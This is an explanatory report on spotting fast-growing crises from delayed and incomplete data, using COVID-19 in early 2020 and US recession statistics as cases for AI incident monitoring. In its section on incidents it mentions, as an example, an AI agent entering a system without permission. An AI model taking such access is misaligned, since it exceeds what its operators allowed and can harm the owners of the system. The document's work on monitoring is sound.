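# Detecting fast-moving AI crises when monitoring data are weak

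## How delay and under-reporting hide a fast-growing problem

Crisis detection means recognising from incomplete information that a dangerous situation has begun and is getting worse. Public-health agencies do this for epidemics, and economists do it for recessions. Governments and AI companies now face the same task with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In each field, decision-makers rely on figures that are out of date and incomplete. This does little harm when a problem grows slowly, but when it doubles every few days or months, the latest published figure can be many times too low.

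### Incidents, near misses and crises

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm or an unauthorised action. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that enters a system without permission has caused an incident even if it damages nothing. Some official definitions are narrower. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if it actually harmed health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that was only potentially harmful an "AI hazard".

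A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses can expose a weakness before it causes harm. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

A crisis is a situation that threatens serious harm and grows faster than normal procedures can handle. How fast that is depends on who is responding, since growth that overwhelms a committee that meets monthly may be routine for an on-call team. A crisis may also not look like one at first. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), written with COVID-19 in view, uses the term "creeping crisis" for a threat whose potential for disruption people do not yet fully understand. Anything that doubles steadily goes through such a phase. A count that starts at one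 and doubles every three days takes three weeks to pass 100, but only nine more days to pass 1,000.

To catch the growth earlier, analysts choose warning indicators in advance. These are observable signs whose change should raise the estimated chance of a crisis. A leading indicator changes before the serious harm arrives, and a lagging one changes afterwards. In an epidemic, rapid public tests and traces of virus in wastewater are leading indicators, while hospital occupancy is a lagging one. In *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023) compared data delays using a model of COVID-19. The simulated outbreak began with 100 exposed people, and restrictions responded automatically to the data. Using data two days old instead of fourteen cut cumulative cases by 80% and lowered the average level of restrictions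 by 6.7%. This was partly because fresher data let the simulated authority react more sharply without overshooting.

Many of the events that leading indicators track never lead to harm. For example, failed break-in attempts by AI agents would give earlier warning than confirmed losses, but most of these attempts might never be followed by a loss.

### The delay multiplier

Reporting delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the data that decision-makers use. Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. These two numbers are enough to estimate how much larger a problem is now than in the latest report.

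Call the doubling time *d* and the delay *L*. If a quantity stands at N₀ on day zero and doubles every *d* days, then on day *t* it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A report that arrives on day *t* shows the level of *L* days earlier, N(t − L). Dividing the true level by the reported one cancels N₀ and leaves

true level ÷ reported level = 2^(L/d)

Each doubling time of delay doubles the ratio of current cases to reported cases. If cases double every 3 days and reports are 12 days old, cases have doubled four times since the count was made. That is a 16-fold increase (2⁴), so a report of 500 cases means there are about 8,000 today.

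The same formula applies to slower processes. A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months and the latest measurement is six months old, there have been one and a half doublings since then, an increase of 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. If the best model had a time horizon of one hour at that measurement, the best model now would have one of about two hours and fifty minutes.

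In early 2020, delays in case data hid how fast COVID-19 was growing in Europe. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before governments restricted contact. Where hospitals did most of the testing, an infection entered the data only after the incubation period and the wait between first symptoms and admission. Together, these averaged at least nine days in almost every estimate the paper examined. Nine days allows three doublings, so cases would grow eightfold before a new measure could show any effect in the case counts. At that rate, doubling the number of hospital beds would give hospitals only three more days before they filled.

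When one delay follows another, their multipliers are multiplied together. If the count doubles every three days, and an event takes six days to notice and confirm and six more to publish, each stage contributes a factor of four. An agency that publishes at once therefore cuts the gap from 16 times to 4. Getting the doubling time wrong can also cause a large error. Early papers on COVID-19 mostly gave doubling times of five to seven days. Someone who assumed six days would have multiplied a nine-day-old figure by 2.8, when the right factor was 8.

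The multiplier assumes that growth continued at the same pace throughout the delay, which the delayed data cannot confirm. If growth stopped a week ago, the corrected figure is too high. It is best read as an estimate of the current level if the pace of growth has not changed. Nowcasting, which means estimating a current value while the data are still incomplete, refines this correction with statistical models of how late reports usually come in.

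### The share of events that enters the record

Delay cures itself if one waits. Under-reporting, the failure of some real events ever to enter the data, does not. The basic relation is

reported events = true events × share reported

Van Heusden and colleagues represent under-reporting and delay in one equation, where the value measured today equals an unknown fraction of the true value some days earlier. For hospital occupancy, they set the fraction at 7.3% and the delay at 14 days. Twenty patients in hospital then correspond to about 274 infected people two weeks ago. If infections had doubled every three days since, there would now be about 7,000 infected people, or about 350 for each hospital patient.

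A low share is less of a problem than it looks, provided it stays constant. If one event in ten enters the record this month and next, the level is wrong by a factor of ten in both months, but the growth rate comes out right. Pellis and colleagues relied on this when they estimated doubling times from case counts that everyone knew to be incomplete. The trouble starts when the share moves. These invented figures compare one month with the next:

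| What changed | True events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events doubled | 1,000 → 2,000 | 10% → 10% | 100 → 200 |
| Detection doubled | 1,000 → 1,000 | 10% → 20% | 100 → 200 |
| Events halved, detection quadrupled | 1,000 → 500 | 10% → 40% | 100 → 200 |
| Events doubled, detection halved | 1,000 → 2,000 | 10% → 5% | 100 → 100 |

Anyone who sees only the last column cannot tell the top three rows apart, even though one is an emergency and another is good news. The bottom row is the most dangerous because a flat line gives people no reason to look closer. The line can easily stay flat when a surge overwhelms the people who file the reports.

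Distinguishing real growth from a change in detection requires information from outside the series. One option is a second data source in which the share of incidents recorded changes for different reasons. Pellis and colleagues compared Italian case counts with hospital and intensive-care bed use, which depends less on how many people get tested, and found similar growth. Another option is a look-back review, which searches old records for incidents missed at the time. If investigators find many, the share detected earlier was lower than previously thought, and part of the recent rise may be due to better detection.

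The share of AI incidents that are detected is mostly unknown, and it seems to depend heavily on who is looking. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that counted only what its monitors flagged would have missed these. Even the full list leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

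Definitions also affect the share of incidents that get recorded. A database that requires realised harm records no near misses, so its share for them is zero. The unit of counting matters as much. If one faulty model fails in a thousand deployments, the record may show one incident or a thousand, and a register that merges repeats can miss the growth entirely. Some harms have no separate events to count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of psychological harm from conversations with AI systems, which occurs continuously at low severity across a very large population. An alarm that sounds whenever such harm is present would never stop. The paper suggests watching instead for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. That seems right, though a rate computed from reports is still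 distorted when the share of harm that gets reported changes.

### Misses and false alarms

Even with prompt and complete data, an indicator only changes how likely a crisis seems. It can miss a crisis or produce a false alarm, a warning that is not followed by the crisis it signals. The probability of a crisis after an alarm depends strongly on how rare such crises are, and most people intuitively misjudge this.

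Suppose a crisis begins in 1% of weeks. A detector catches 90% of those weeks and also sounds in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 weeks:

- A crisis begins in 100 weeks. The detector sounds in 90 of them and misses 10.
- No crisis begins in the other 9,900. The detector sounds in 495 of them.

That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are true, or about 15%. A detector that sounds fairly accurate is wrong roughly six times out of seven when it goes off, simply because ordinary weeks are so much more common. (Forecasters use "false alarm rate" sometimes for the 5% and sometimes for the 85%, so it pays to check which one a vendor or an agency is quoting.)

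The alarm is still informative because it raises the chance of a crisis from 1% to 15%, while a week without an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. Reducing false alarms would make alarms far more trustworthy than catching the last few crises would. If the system caught every crisis but still gave false alarms in 5% of ordinary weeks, the share of alarms that are true would rise only to 17%. If it kept its original catch rate but gave false alarms in 1% of ordinary weeks, that share would rise to 48%.

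If a second detector with the same error rates also sounds an alarm that week, the chance of a crisis rises to about 77%, but only if the two detectors err independently. Two dashboards that draw on one company's logs will tend to be wrong together, so the second adds little evidence.

Most detectors have an adjustable sensitivity, and raising it means fewer misses but more false alarms. Overloaded staff tend to stop taking alerts seriously, and Sidhu and colleagues list balancing sensitivity against this "alert fatigue" among the unsolved problems of AI monitoring. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the error rates.

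### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

Weather forecasters worked out a simple rule for this about a century ago. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the derivation. Protective action costs *C* whether or not the bad event comes. Without it, the event causes a loss, here written *H* for harm because *L* already stands for delay. If the probability of the event is *p*, the average cost of doing nothing is *p* × *H*. Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *H*, which is to say when

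p > C ÷ H

Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the crisis exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the probability is above 10%.

Cost-loss ratios are often low in practice. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loads and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These ratios are all below 0.15, so all these users should act on an alarm that has a 15% chance of being true.

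Applied to the invented detector, the rule gives the following totals over 10,000 weeks, if each crisis without protection costs $100 million and action prevents the whole loss (figures in millions of dollars):

| Policy | Action costs 5 | Action costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 3,925 | 18,550 |
| Act every week | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Act only when a crisis is really coming | 500 | 3,000 |

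A detector whose alarms are false 85% of the time still provides nearly two-thirds of the benefit of perfect foresight if the response is minor, but acting on its alarms is worse than ignoring them if the response is drastic. An alarm with a 15% chance of being right therefore usually justifies only a minor measure, such as calling in extra analysts or suspending one risky activity for a day. The drastic measure can wait until further evidence, perhaps from the second independent detector, raises the probability above 30%.

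The rule relies on assumptions that are harder to meet in fast crises. It assumes that the costs and losses are known. If the loss could be anywhere between $20 million and $500 million, an action that costs $5 million has a threshold between 25% and 1%, so an alarm indicating a 15% chance of a crisis is not enough to decide whether to act. The rule also assumes that the action works. Richardson shows that when protection is partial, the cost should be divided by only the part of the loss that the action can prevent. A $5 million measure that averts only a third of a $100 million loss therefore has a threshold of 15%, not 5%. Preparing for the wrong scenario gives this kind of partial protection. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the preparations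 did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

The threshold for acting also depends on attitudes to risk and to warnings. The simple cost-loss rule minimises average expense over many repetitions, which is little help to a government facing one irreversible disaster. A risk-averse decision-maker should act at a lower probability. However, Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modelled users who stop complying after too many false alarms, and found that the best threshold can then be higher than the cost-loss ratio. This objection matters most for public warnings that need mass cooperation, and less for a measure that a small technical team can take quietly.

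The most important assumption here is that the consequences do not change with time. Richardson notes that the results hold as long as this is true, but it is false in a crisis that doubles. In another simulation, van Heusden and colleagues kept the starting number of infections and the average level of restriction the same over 125 days and varied only the order of the restrictions. Steady restrictions produced a cumulative count of about 48,500. Tightening first and relaxing later reduced it to 34,800, while relaxing first and tightening later raised it to 95,200. If an action that costs 5 would prevent a loss of 100 today but only 50 after one more doubling, the probability of loss needed to justify acting rises from 5% to 10%. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only when that evidence is likely to arrive soon enough and to change the decision.

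The weakest input for AI is probably *p*, the chance of a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. They describe five strategies a government could choose, including "no-regret", which selects measures that are useful in any future and do not backfire. Under the cost-loss rule, people who disagree about *p* can often still agree on measures whose cost is small relative to the loss. Someone who puts the chance of a crisis at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% will both accept a measure with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, but they will disagree about one with a ratio of 20%. If they have that argument during a crisis with a three-day doubling time, the problem doubles for every three days they spend arguing. This is the reason to have an escalation trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges someone to report an event or act on it.

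## COVID-19 in early 2020

In mid-January 2020, three infected travellers from Wuhan turned out to be better evidence of the size of the city's new coronavirus outbreak than its official case count. Doctors had found two of them in Thailand and one in Japan. In Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, the outbreak seemed small and under control from the official figures. Laboratories had confirmed 41 cases by 16 January, two of them fatal, and most patients had links to a seafood market that had been closed since 1 January.

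### Estimating an outbreak from three travellers

On 17 January, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, used the travellers to estimate how many people in Wuhan were seriously ill. The group, based at Imperial College London, started from a simple relation:

total cases = cases detected abroad ÷ chance that one case travels and tests positive abroad

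To get the chance, they multiplied a daily probability of travel by the number of days available for it. Wuhan's airport sent about 3,301 passengers abroad each day and served 19 million people, so on any given day roughly one person in 5,756 left the country by air. An infected person had about ten days in which to fly before doctors recognised the disease: five or six days of incubation, then four or five between first symptoms and detection. Over ten days the chance comes to one in 576. Each traveller therefore stands for about 576 cases, and three travellers for about 1,727. The group's statistical fit gave 1,723 people with symptoms by 12 January, which is 42 times the official 41. (The confirmed count reached 45 on 17 January, according to *Preliminary assessment of the international spreading risk* (2020).)

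The 95% confidence interval ran from 427 to 4,471. It is wide because a count of three depends heavily on luck, and it allows for no other source of error. To see how much the inputs mattered, Imai and colleagues changed them one at a time:

| Assumption | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,723 | 427–4,471 |
| Airport serves 11 million people | 996 | 246–2,586 |
| Eight days to detection | 2,155 | 535–5,590 |
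| Two cases abroad | 1,149 | 190–3,549 |
| Four cases abroad | 2,298 | 712–5,341 |

Even 190, the lowest figure in the table, is more than four times the 44 cases then reported worldwide.

The most doubtful assumption, which the table does not vary, is that other countries detected every infected traveller. *Estimating the number of undetected COVID-19 cases among travellers from mainland China* later used Singapore's surveillance as a benchmark and concluded that about 70% of the cases exported from Wuhan had gone undetected. If that share already applied in mid-January, the estimate should have been about 5,700. Two other possible errors would inflate the estimate by making infected people more likely to travel than the average resident. Some may have flown abroad to seek treatment, and wealthier residents, who fly more, may have been more exposed. Imai and colleagues named both problems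 but had no data to correct for them.

A later model, in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, estimated 6,733 infections in Wuhan between 1 and 18 January (range 3,500 to 10,914). That figure includes mild infections, whereas Imperial counted only people ill enough to need hospital care, so the two estimates do not conflict.

An estimate within a factor of three or four was good enough for the decision at hand. Animals at one market could plausibly have caused 41 cases, but could not easily have caused well over a thousand severe ones. Imai and colleagues warned that sustained human-to-human transmission "should not be ruled out". They recommended that surveillance include every patient hospitalised with pneumonia or severe respiratory disease in the Wuhan area and in well-connected Chinese cities. Chinese officials publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission three days later.

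The method was much worse at measuring growth. Imperial's second report, also titled *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), raised the estimate to 4,000 cases by 18 January. The two estimates together would imply that cases were doubling about every five days. The group warned against that conclusion because there were very few exported cases and they were reported late.

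### Nowcasting with a reporting triangle

Nowcasting estimates cases that will enter the record but have not done so yet, whereas the exported-case method estimates cases that may never enter it. Nowcasting usually starts with a reporting triangle, a table that sorts events by the day they happened and by how long they took to be reported. Epidemiologists adapted the idea from insurers, who need to estimate claims that customers have yet to file.

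In this invented example, today is Saturday and every case reaches the authorities within three days:

| Symptoms began | Reported same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Wednesday | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 150 |
| Thursday | 76 | 57 | 38 | ? | 171 |
| Friday | 96 | 72 | ? | ? | 168 |
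| Saturday | 120 | ? | ? | ? | 120 |

The totals appear to peak on Thursday and then fall. A nowcast corrects them in two steps, which Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, set out in more general form:

1. Estimate the delay distribution from the complete rows. Of the 370 cases from Monday to Wednesday, 148 (40%) arrived the same day, 111 (30%) a day later, 74 (20%) after two days and 37 (10%) after three. So 40% of cases are in the record by the end of the day itself, 70% after one day and 90% after two.
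2. Divide each incomplete total by the share that should have arrived. Thursday becomes 171 ÷ 0.9 = 190, Friday 168 ÷ 0.7 = 240 and Saturday 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300.

Cases have in fact risen by at least 20% every day. The correction is largest, and least certain, for the newest day. To measure the uncertainty, Johnson and colleagues rerun the calculation for past dates, using only the reports that had arrived by then, and compare each nowcast with the final count. Although the method is simple, they found that most health agencies still publish uncorrected figures or omit the most recent days. Omitting them avoids the false decline but discards the newest information.

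The calculation fails when the reporting delay changes. Suppose laboratories speed up on Saturday and report 60% of the day's cases immediately instead of 40%. The 120 reports then represent 200 cases, but the nowcast still gives 300 and shows a surge that never happened. If too many samples arrive and the laboratories slow to 20%, the same 120 reports represent 600 cases, and the nowcast of 300 shows only half of them.

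In Wuhan, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis fell from 20 days in the earliest phase of the outbreak to 3 in the last, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*. A statistician who estimated the delay in January and used it in March to correct for cases not yet reported would have scaled up the latest counts far too much. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring such shifts can severely bias the results, and dealt with them by letting the delay distribution change every two weeks. At the start of an outbreak of a new disease, no day's count is complete yet, so analysts can't learn the delay from earlier data. They can borrow a delay distribution from another place or disease, but they have to trust that it fits.

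### The count that jumped in Hubei

Nowcasting also assumes that the definition of a "case" stays the same from week to week, but in China it changed. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, counted seven official versions between 15 January and 3 March. Under version 1, a confirmed case required a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia (including a failed course of antibiotics) and a sample whose whole genome closely matched the new virus. Three days later, version 2 dropped the antibiotics requirement and accepted PCR, a faster laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. Version 4 included patients with links to other affected areas and required fewer symptoms.

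Version 5 of China's case definition, in force from 4 February, was the broadest. It allowed doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to diagnose a suspected case from a lung scan without a laboratory test. Chinese authorities said this would get patients into treatment sooner, which was probably true, since the province had too few tests. But it also meant that new case counts could not be compared directly with earlier ones. The World Health Organization's (WHO) daily *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) listed 2,022 new cases for all of China on 12 February. Overnight, Hubei alone reported 14,840, of which 13,332 were clinical diagnoses. WHO left these clinical diagnoses out of its total "for consistency", reported 1,820 new cases for the country, and asked China when the extra patients had fallen ill. A day later, WHO (2020) began listing the two kinds of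 case side by side, which is better because readers can follow either series.

*Spatiotemporal analysis* estimates that the effective reproduction number in Wuhan, the average number of people each patient infects, fell below 1 on 8 February. The largest daily increase of the outbreak therefore appeared in the data after the epidemic had begun to shrink. Anyone who took this jump at face value would have concluded that the epidemic was growing rapidly.

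Tsang and colleagues estimated how much each revision raised the share of infections that became cases: 7.1 times from version 1 to 2, 2.8 times from 2 to 4, and 4.2 times from 4 to 5. Multiplied together, that is a factor of more than 80 in three weeks. Had version 5 applied from the start, with enough tests to go round, they think China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February instead of 55,508. They also recalculated the speed of growth before the lockdown of 23 January:

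| Area | Doubling time from raw counts | After correcting for definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 4.5 days | 8.7 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 3.9 days | 7.0 days |
| Rest of mainland China | 3.6 days | 7.0 days |

The official Chinese counts made the epidemic look smaller and faster-growing than it was, though how much faster is uncertain. The model attributes sudden rises in cases to the new case definitions, but testing capacity and the epidemic were growing at the same time. Pellis and colleagues estimated a three-day doubling time for Europe, and Italian hospital data supported it. This suggests that the virus could spread much faster than the corrected Chinese figures imply.

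### Looking only where the virus was expected

In the United States, the count of COVID-19 cases was misleadingly low because health authorities tested so few people. During January they tested 210 people with symptoms, according to *Persons Evaluated for 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020). Of these, 70% qualified only because of their travel and another 20% because of close contact with a confirmed case. Such criteria are unlikely to detect local spread, and the lack of local cases then seems to justify them. Between 21 January and 23 February, public-health agencies detected 14 cases, all connected with travel from China. Laboratories first confirmed a case without such a link on 26 February, in a Californian who had been ill since 13 February. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2020) did not extend testing to people in hospital with severe respiratory illness and no known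 source of infection until the end of the month.

Faulty test kits made the shortage worse. The CDC began shipping its kits to state laboratories on 5 February, and within days several laboratories reported positive reactions in samples that contained no virus. The kit looked for three stretches of a viral gene. A positive result on only one or two of them counted as inconclusive, so the laboratory had to repeat the test and, if the result was still inconclusive, ask the CDC how to send in the specimen. In the CDC's own investigation, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues ran a kit from the first batch on pure water (*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, 2021). The component for the third stretch gave a false positive 97% of the time because of a design flaw. The component for the first stretch did so 2% of the time because of contamination in a CDC laboratory.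 *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, attributed the failure to the agency's own controls.

European laboratories also received contaminated materials, which delayed some countries. But *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports that 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could already test by 29 January. With so many laboratories, one bad batch was less likely to prevent testing across the continent. When American testing finally expanded, from fewer than 300 people a day in late February to more than 10,000 in early March, confirmed cases rose sharply, partly because detection had improved.

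### Evidence from outside the case counts

The Seattle Flu Study came closest to providing an independent check in time. Since November 2018 it had collected swabs from people with respiratory symptoms across the Seattle area, whether or not they had travelled. In late February 2020 the team began testing the swabs for the new coronavirus, and on 28 February it found a positive one taken four days earlier.

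The team then retrospectively tested its stored samples, and *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020) combined the results with other evidence. None of the 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February was positive. In the week from 21 February, 8 of 1,255 were positive (0.6%), and in the following week 29 of 1,862 were (1.6%). These shares are less sensitive than raw case counts to the volume of testing. With no positives among the 5,270 earlier samples, the true share among the kind of patients sampled was probably below 0.06%, which argues against the popular theory that the virus had been widespread in Seattle since the new year.

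The New York Times reported in March 2020 that officials had for weeks refused the researchers permission to test their swabs for the coronavirus. The stored samples suggest that the refusal delayed detection by only about a week, since testing would not have found the virus before 21 February.

Jorden and colleagues report genetic evidence that most early viruses from Seattle descended from a single ancestor that existed between about 18 January and 9 February. Post-mortem tests also identified two Californians who had died of COVID-19 in February without having travelled abroad, one of them on 6 February. The virus had therefore spread undetected for several weeks. Emergency departments in 14 of the counties hit early had shown no unusual rise in COVID-like illness before 28 February, partly because there were still few infections and partly because influenza was causing similar visits.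 According to *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, its team's sequencing of a local case on 29 February soon led to social distancing in the Seattle area and to testing criteria that put more weight on people who had not travelled.

Excess deaths, the deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, provide a check that doesn't depend on testing for the virus. On 4 May 2020, Italy's statistics office and its National Institute of Health published a comparison of deaths from 20 February to 31 March with the average for 2015 to 2019, in municipalities that cover most of the country. They found about 25,000 more deaths than usual, only 54% of which were of people diagnosed with COVID-19. The rest included people with undiagnosed infections and people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. Excess deaths are useful for establishing how large a disaster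 was, but they come too late to warn of one, because people die weeks after infection and registering deaths takes more time.

Wastewater is faster, because infected people shed the virus whether or not they see a doctor. In New Haven, Connecticut, Yale researchers measured viral RNA in sewage sludge during the spring of 2020. RNA levels rose and fell six to eight days ahead of published test results, but only zero to two days ahead of the same results arranged by swab date. Most of the apparent lead therefore came from delays in the official figures, which faster publication or a nowcast could have reduced. Sewage has a clearer advantage where few people get tested. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics through a global network* models the sampling of aircraft wastewater. It calculates the chance of detection much as Imperial did, by multiplying the probabilities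 that an infected person flies, sheds the virus, uses the toilet on board and leaves a sample that tests positive. But laboratories must know which virus to test for, and the genome of the new virus became public only around 12 January.

### Acting before confirmation

Taiwan acted on much less evidence than this. On 31 December 2019, with no confirmed case of its own and no name for the disease, it sent officials aboard flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and pneumonia before they left the plane. Wang, Ng and Brook (2020) record in *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* that within a week doctors had to report any patient with a fever or respiratory symptoms who had been in Wuhan in the previous 14 days. The government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before the first confirmed case. Taiwan ended 2020 with seven COVID-19 deaths among more than 23 million people.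 Its island geography and the institutions it built after the SARS outbreak of 2003 helped, so the early start does not fully explain the low death toll. Still, checking a few flights costs so little compared with an epidemic that the cost-loss rule would favour it even if an epidemic were very unlikely.

Britain confirmed its first cases on 31 January but did not order people to stay at home until 23 March. On 12 March it stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital, so it missed most new infections as the spread accelerated. The next day the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, recorded that data for its models were arriving five to seven days late and that Britain had more cases than the group had thought. If cases double every three days, they grow three- to fivefold during a delay of that length.

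The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its November 2025 report on core decision-making, judged the response "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That estimate depends on what people would have done without an order, since many were already staying at home. The inquiry also called February 2020 a lost month, as had the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response in its 2021 review of the international response for WHO. The panel found that many governments had preferred to wait and see. By February they knew of human-to-human transmission and had watched Wuhan's hospitals fill, so missing data explain only part of the delay.

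### The duty to notify

A legal duty to warn other countries already existed. The International Health Regulations, a treaty binding on 196 states, require a government to assess urgent events within 48 hours of hearing about them. Its officials put four questions to each:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
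- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, always require notification. WHO can also act on other sources, such as news reports, and ask a state to verify them. The state must then give an initial reply within 24 hours.

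A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a large, well-connected city would seem to meet at least two of the four criteria in the International Health Regulations, which is enough to require a government to notify WHO. According to WHO's timeline, however, its office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for information on 1 January and received details of 44 patients on 3 January. The 24-hour limit for notification did little to prevent this delay, because it starts only when a government has assessed the event. Local officials who hesitate to pass bad news upwards can delay that assessment, and WHO has no power to inspect or punish.

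WHO was also slow to declare a public health emergency of international concern, which its director-general can do on the advice of an expert committee. The committee first met on 22 January and could not agree, and the declaration came on the 30th. The Independent Panel thought there were already sufficient grounds at the first meeting. In 2024 member states added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but each government still makes the first assessment of events on its own territory. A declaration also obliges governments to do very little, since WHO's accompanying recommendations are not binding. The treaty thus has a trigger for reporting an outbreak but none for acting on the report, and governments let most of February 2020 pass after the declaration.

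## Official statistics on recessions and AI-related job losses

Governments measure their economies far more thoroughly than anyone could measure a new virus in January 2020, but the first official estimate for the worst quarter of the 2008 financial crisis included less than half of the fall in US output. On 30 January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated that gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, had shrunk at an annualised rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. After many revisions, the estimate is now about 8.5%.

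### Why first estimates miss turning points

| BEA estimate published | Annualised change in GDP, fourth quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | −3.8% |
| February 2009 | −6.2% |
| March 2009 | −6.3% |
| July 2009 | −5.4% |
| July 2010 | −6.8% |
| July 2011 | −8.9% |

An annualised rate is the change that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a year. The first estimate therefore meant that output had fallen by about 1% in three months, and the 2011 estimate meant a fall of 2.3%.

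BEA publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends. It still lacks the quarter's final month of data on inventories and foreign trade, and much of the data on services, so it fills the gaps largely by extending recent trends. This works well until the economy changes direction. In January 2009, BEA assumed that unsold goods were piling up, which added 1.3 percentage points to measured growth. It removed most of that a month later, when it had fuller data.

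Employment surveys have a similar weakness. When a firm closes, it often stops replying, and new firms are not yet in the sample. Statisticians estimate the effect of both on employment from past patterns, which overstates employment when a downturn begins. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported that employers had cut 159,000 jobs in September 2008, but it now puts the loss at more than 400,000.

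The official dating of recessions is slower still. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation of economists, sets the dates. On 1 December 2008, eleven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the committee announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. It waits on purpose, because it wants dates that later revisions will not overturn, so its announcements help historians but have almost no value as warnings.

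The early figures probably affected policy. In January 2009 the incoming Obama administration's economists projected that unemployment would peak near 8% with a stimulus and near 9% without one. It reached 10% that October. The president signed the $787 billion stimulus law on 17 February, ten days before BEA revised its estimate of the annualized fall in GDP from 3.8% to 6.2%. Better data might not have persuaded Congress to spend more, but they would have shown that the recession was worse than the plan assumed.

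### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a faster signal in 2019. It uses only the unemployment rate, which comes out within days of the month's end and which BLS hardly revises. First, average the rate over the latest three months:

Ū(t) = [U(t) + U(t−1) + U(t−2)] ÷ 3

Then subtract the lowest such average from the previous twelve months:

S(t) = Ū(t) − min[Ū(t−1), …, Ū(t−12)]

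The Sahm rule signals that a recession has begun when its value is 0.50 percentage points or more. It would have signaled a recession in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the committee announced one. Sahm designed the rule to trigger automatic government payments to households, worth about 0.7% of GDP, without waiting for Congress to agree that there was a recession.

The Sahm rule was triggered in August 2024, when BLS published July's unemployment rate. The rates for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the indicator was 0.53 percentage points, just above the rule's threshold of 0.5. It rose slightly further in August and was below the threshold again by October.

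No recession followed. GDP grew at an annual rate of around 3% in the middle of 2024, and the dating committee has not placed a recession in that year. Sahm herself doubted the signal at the time. Unemployment can rise because people lose jobs or because more people start looking for work, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. In 2023 and 2024, immigration had added many job-seekers.

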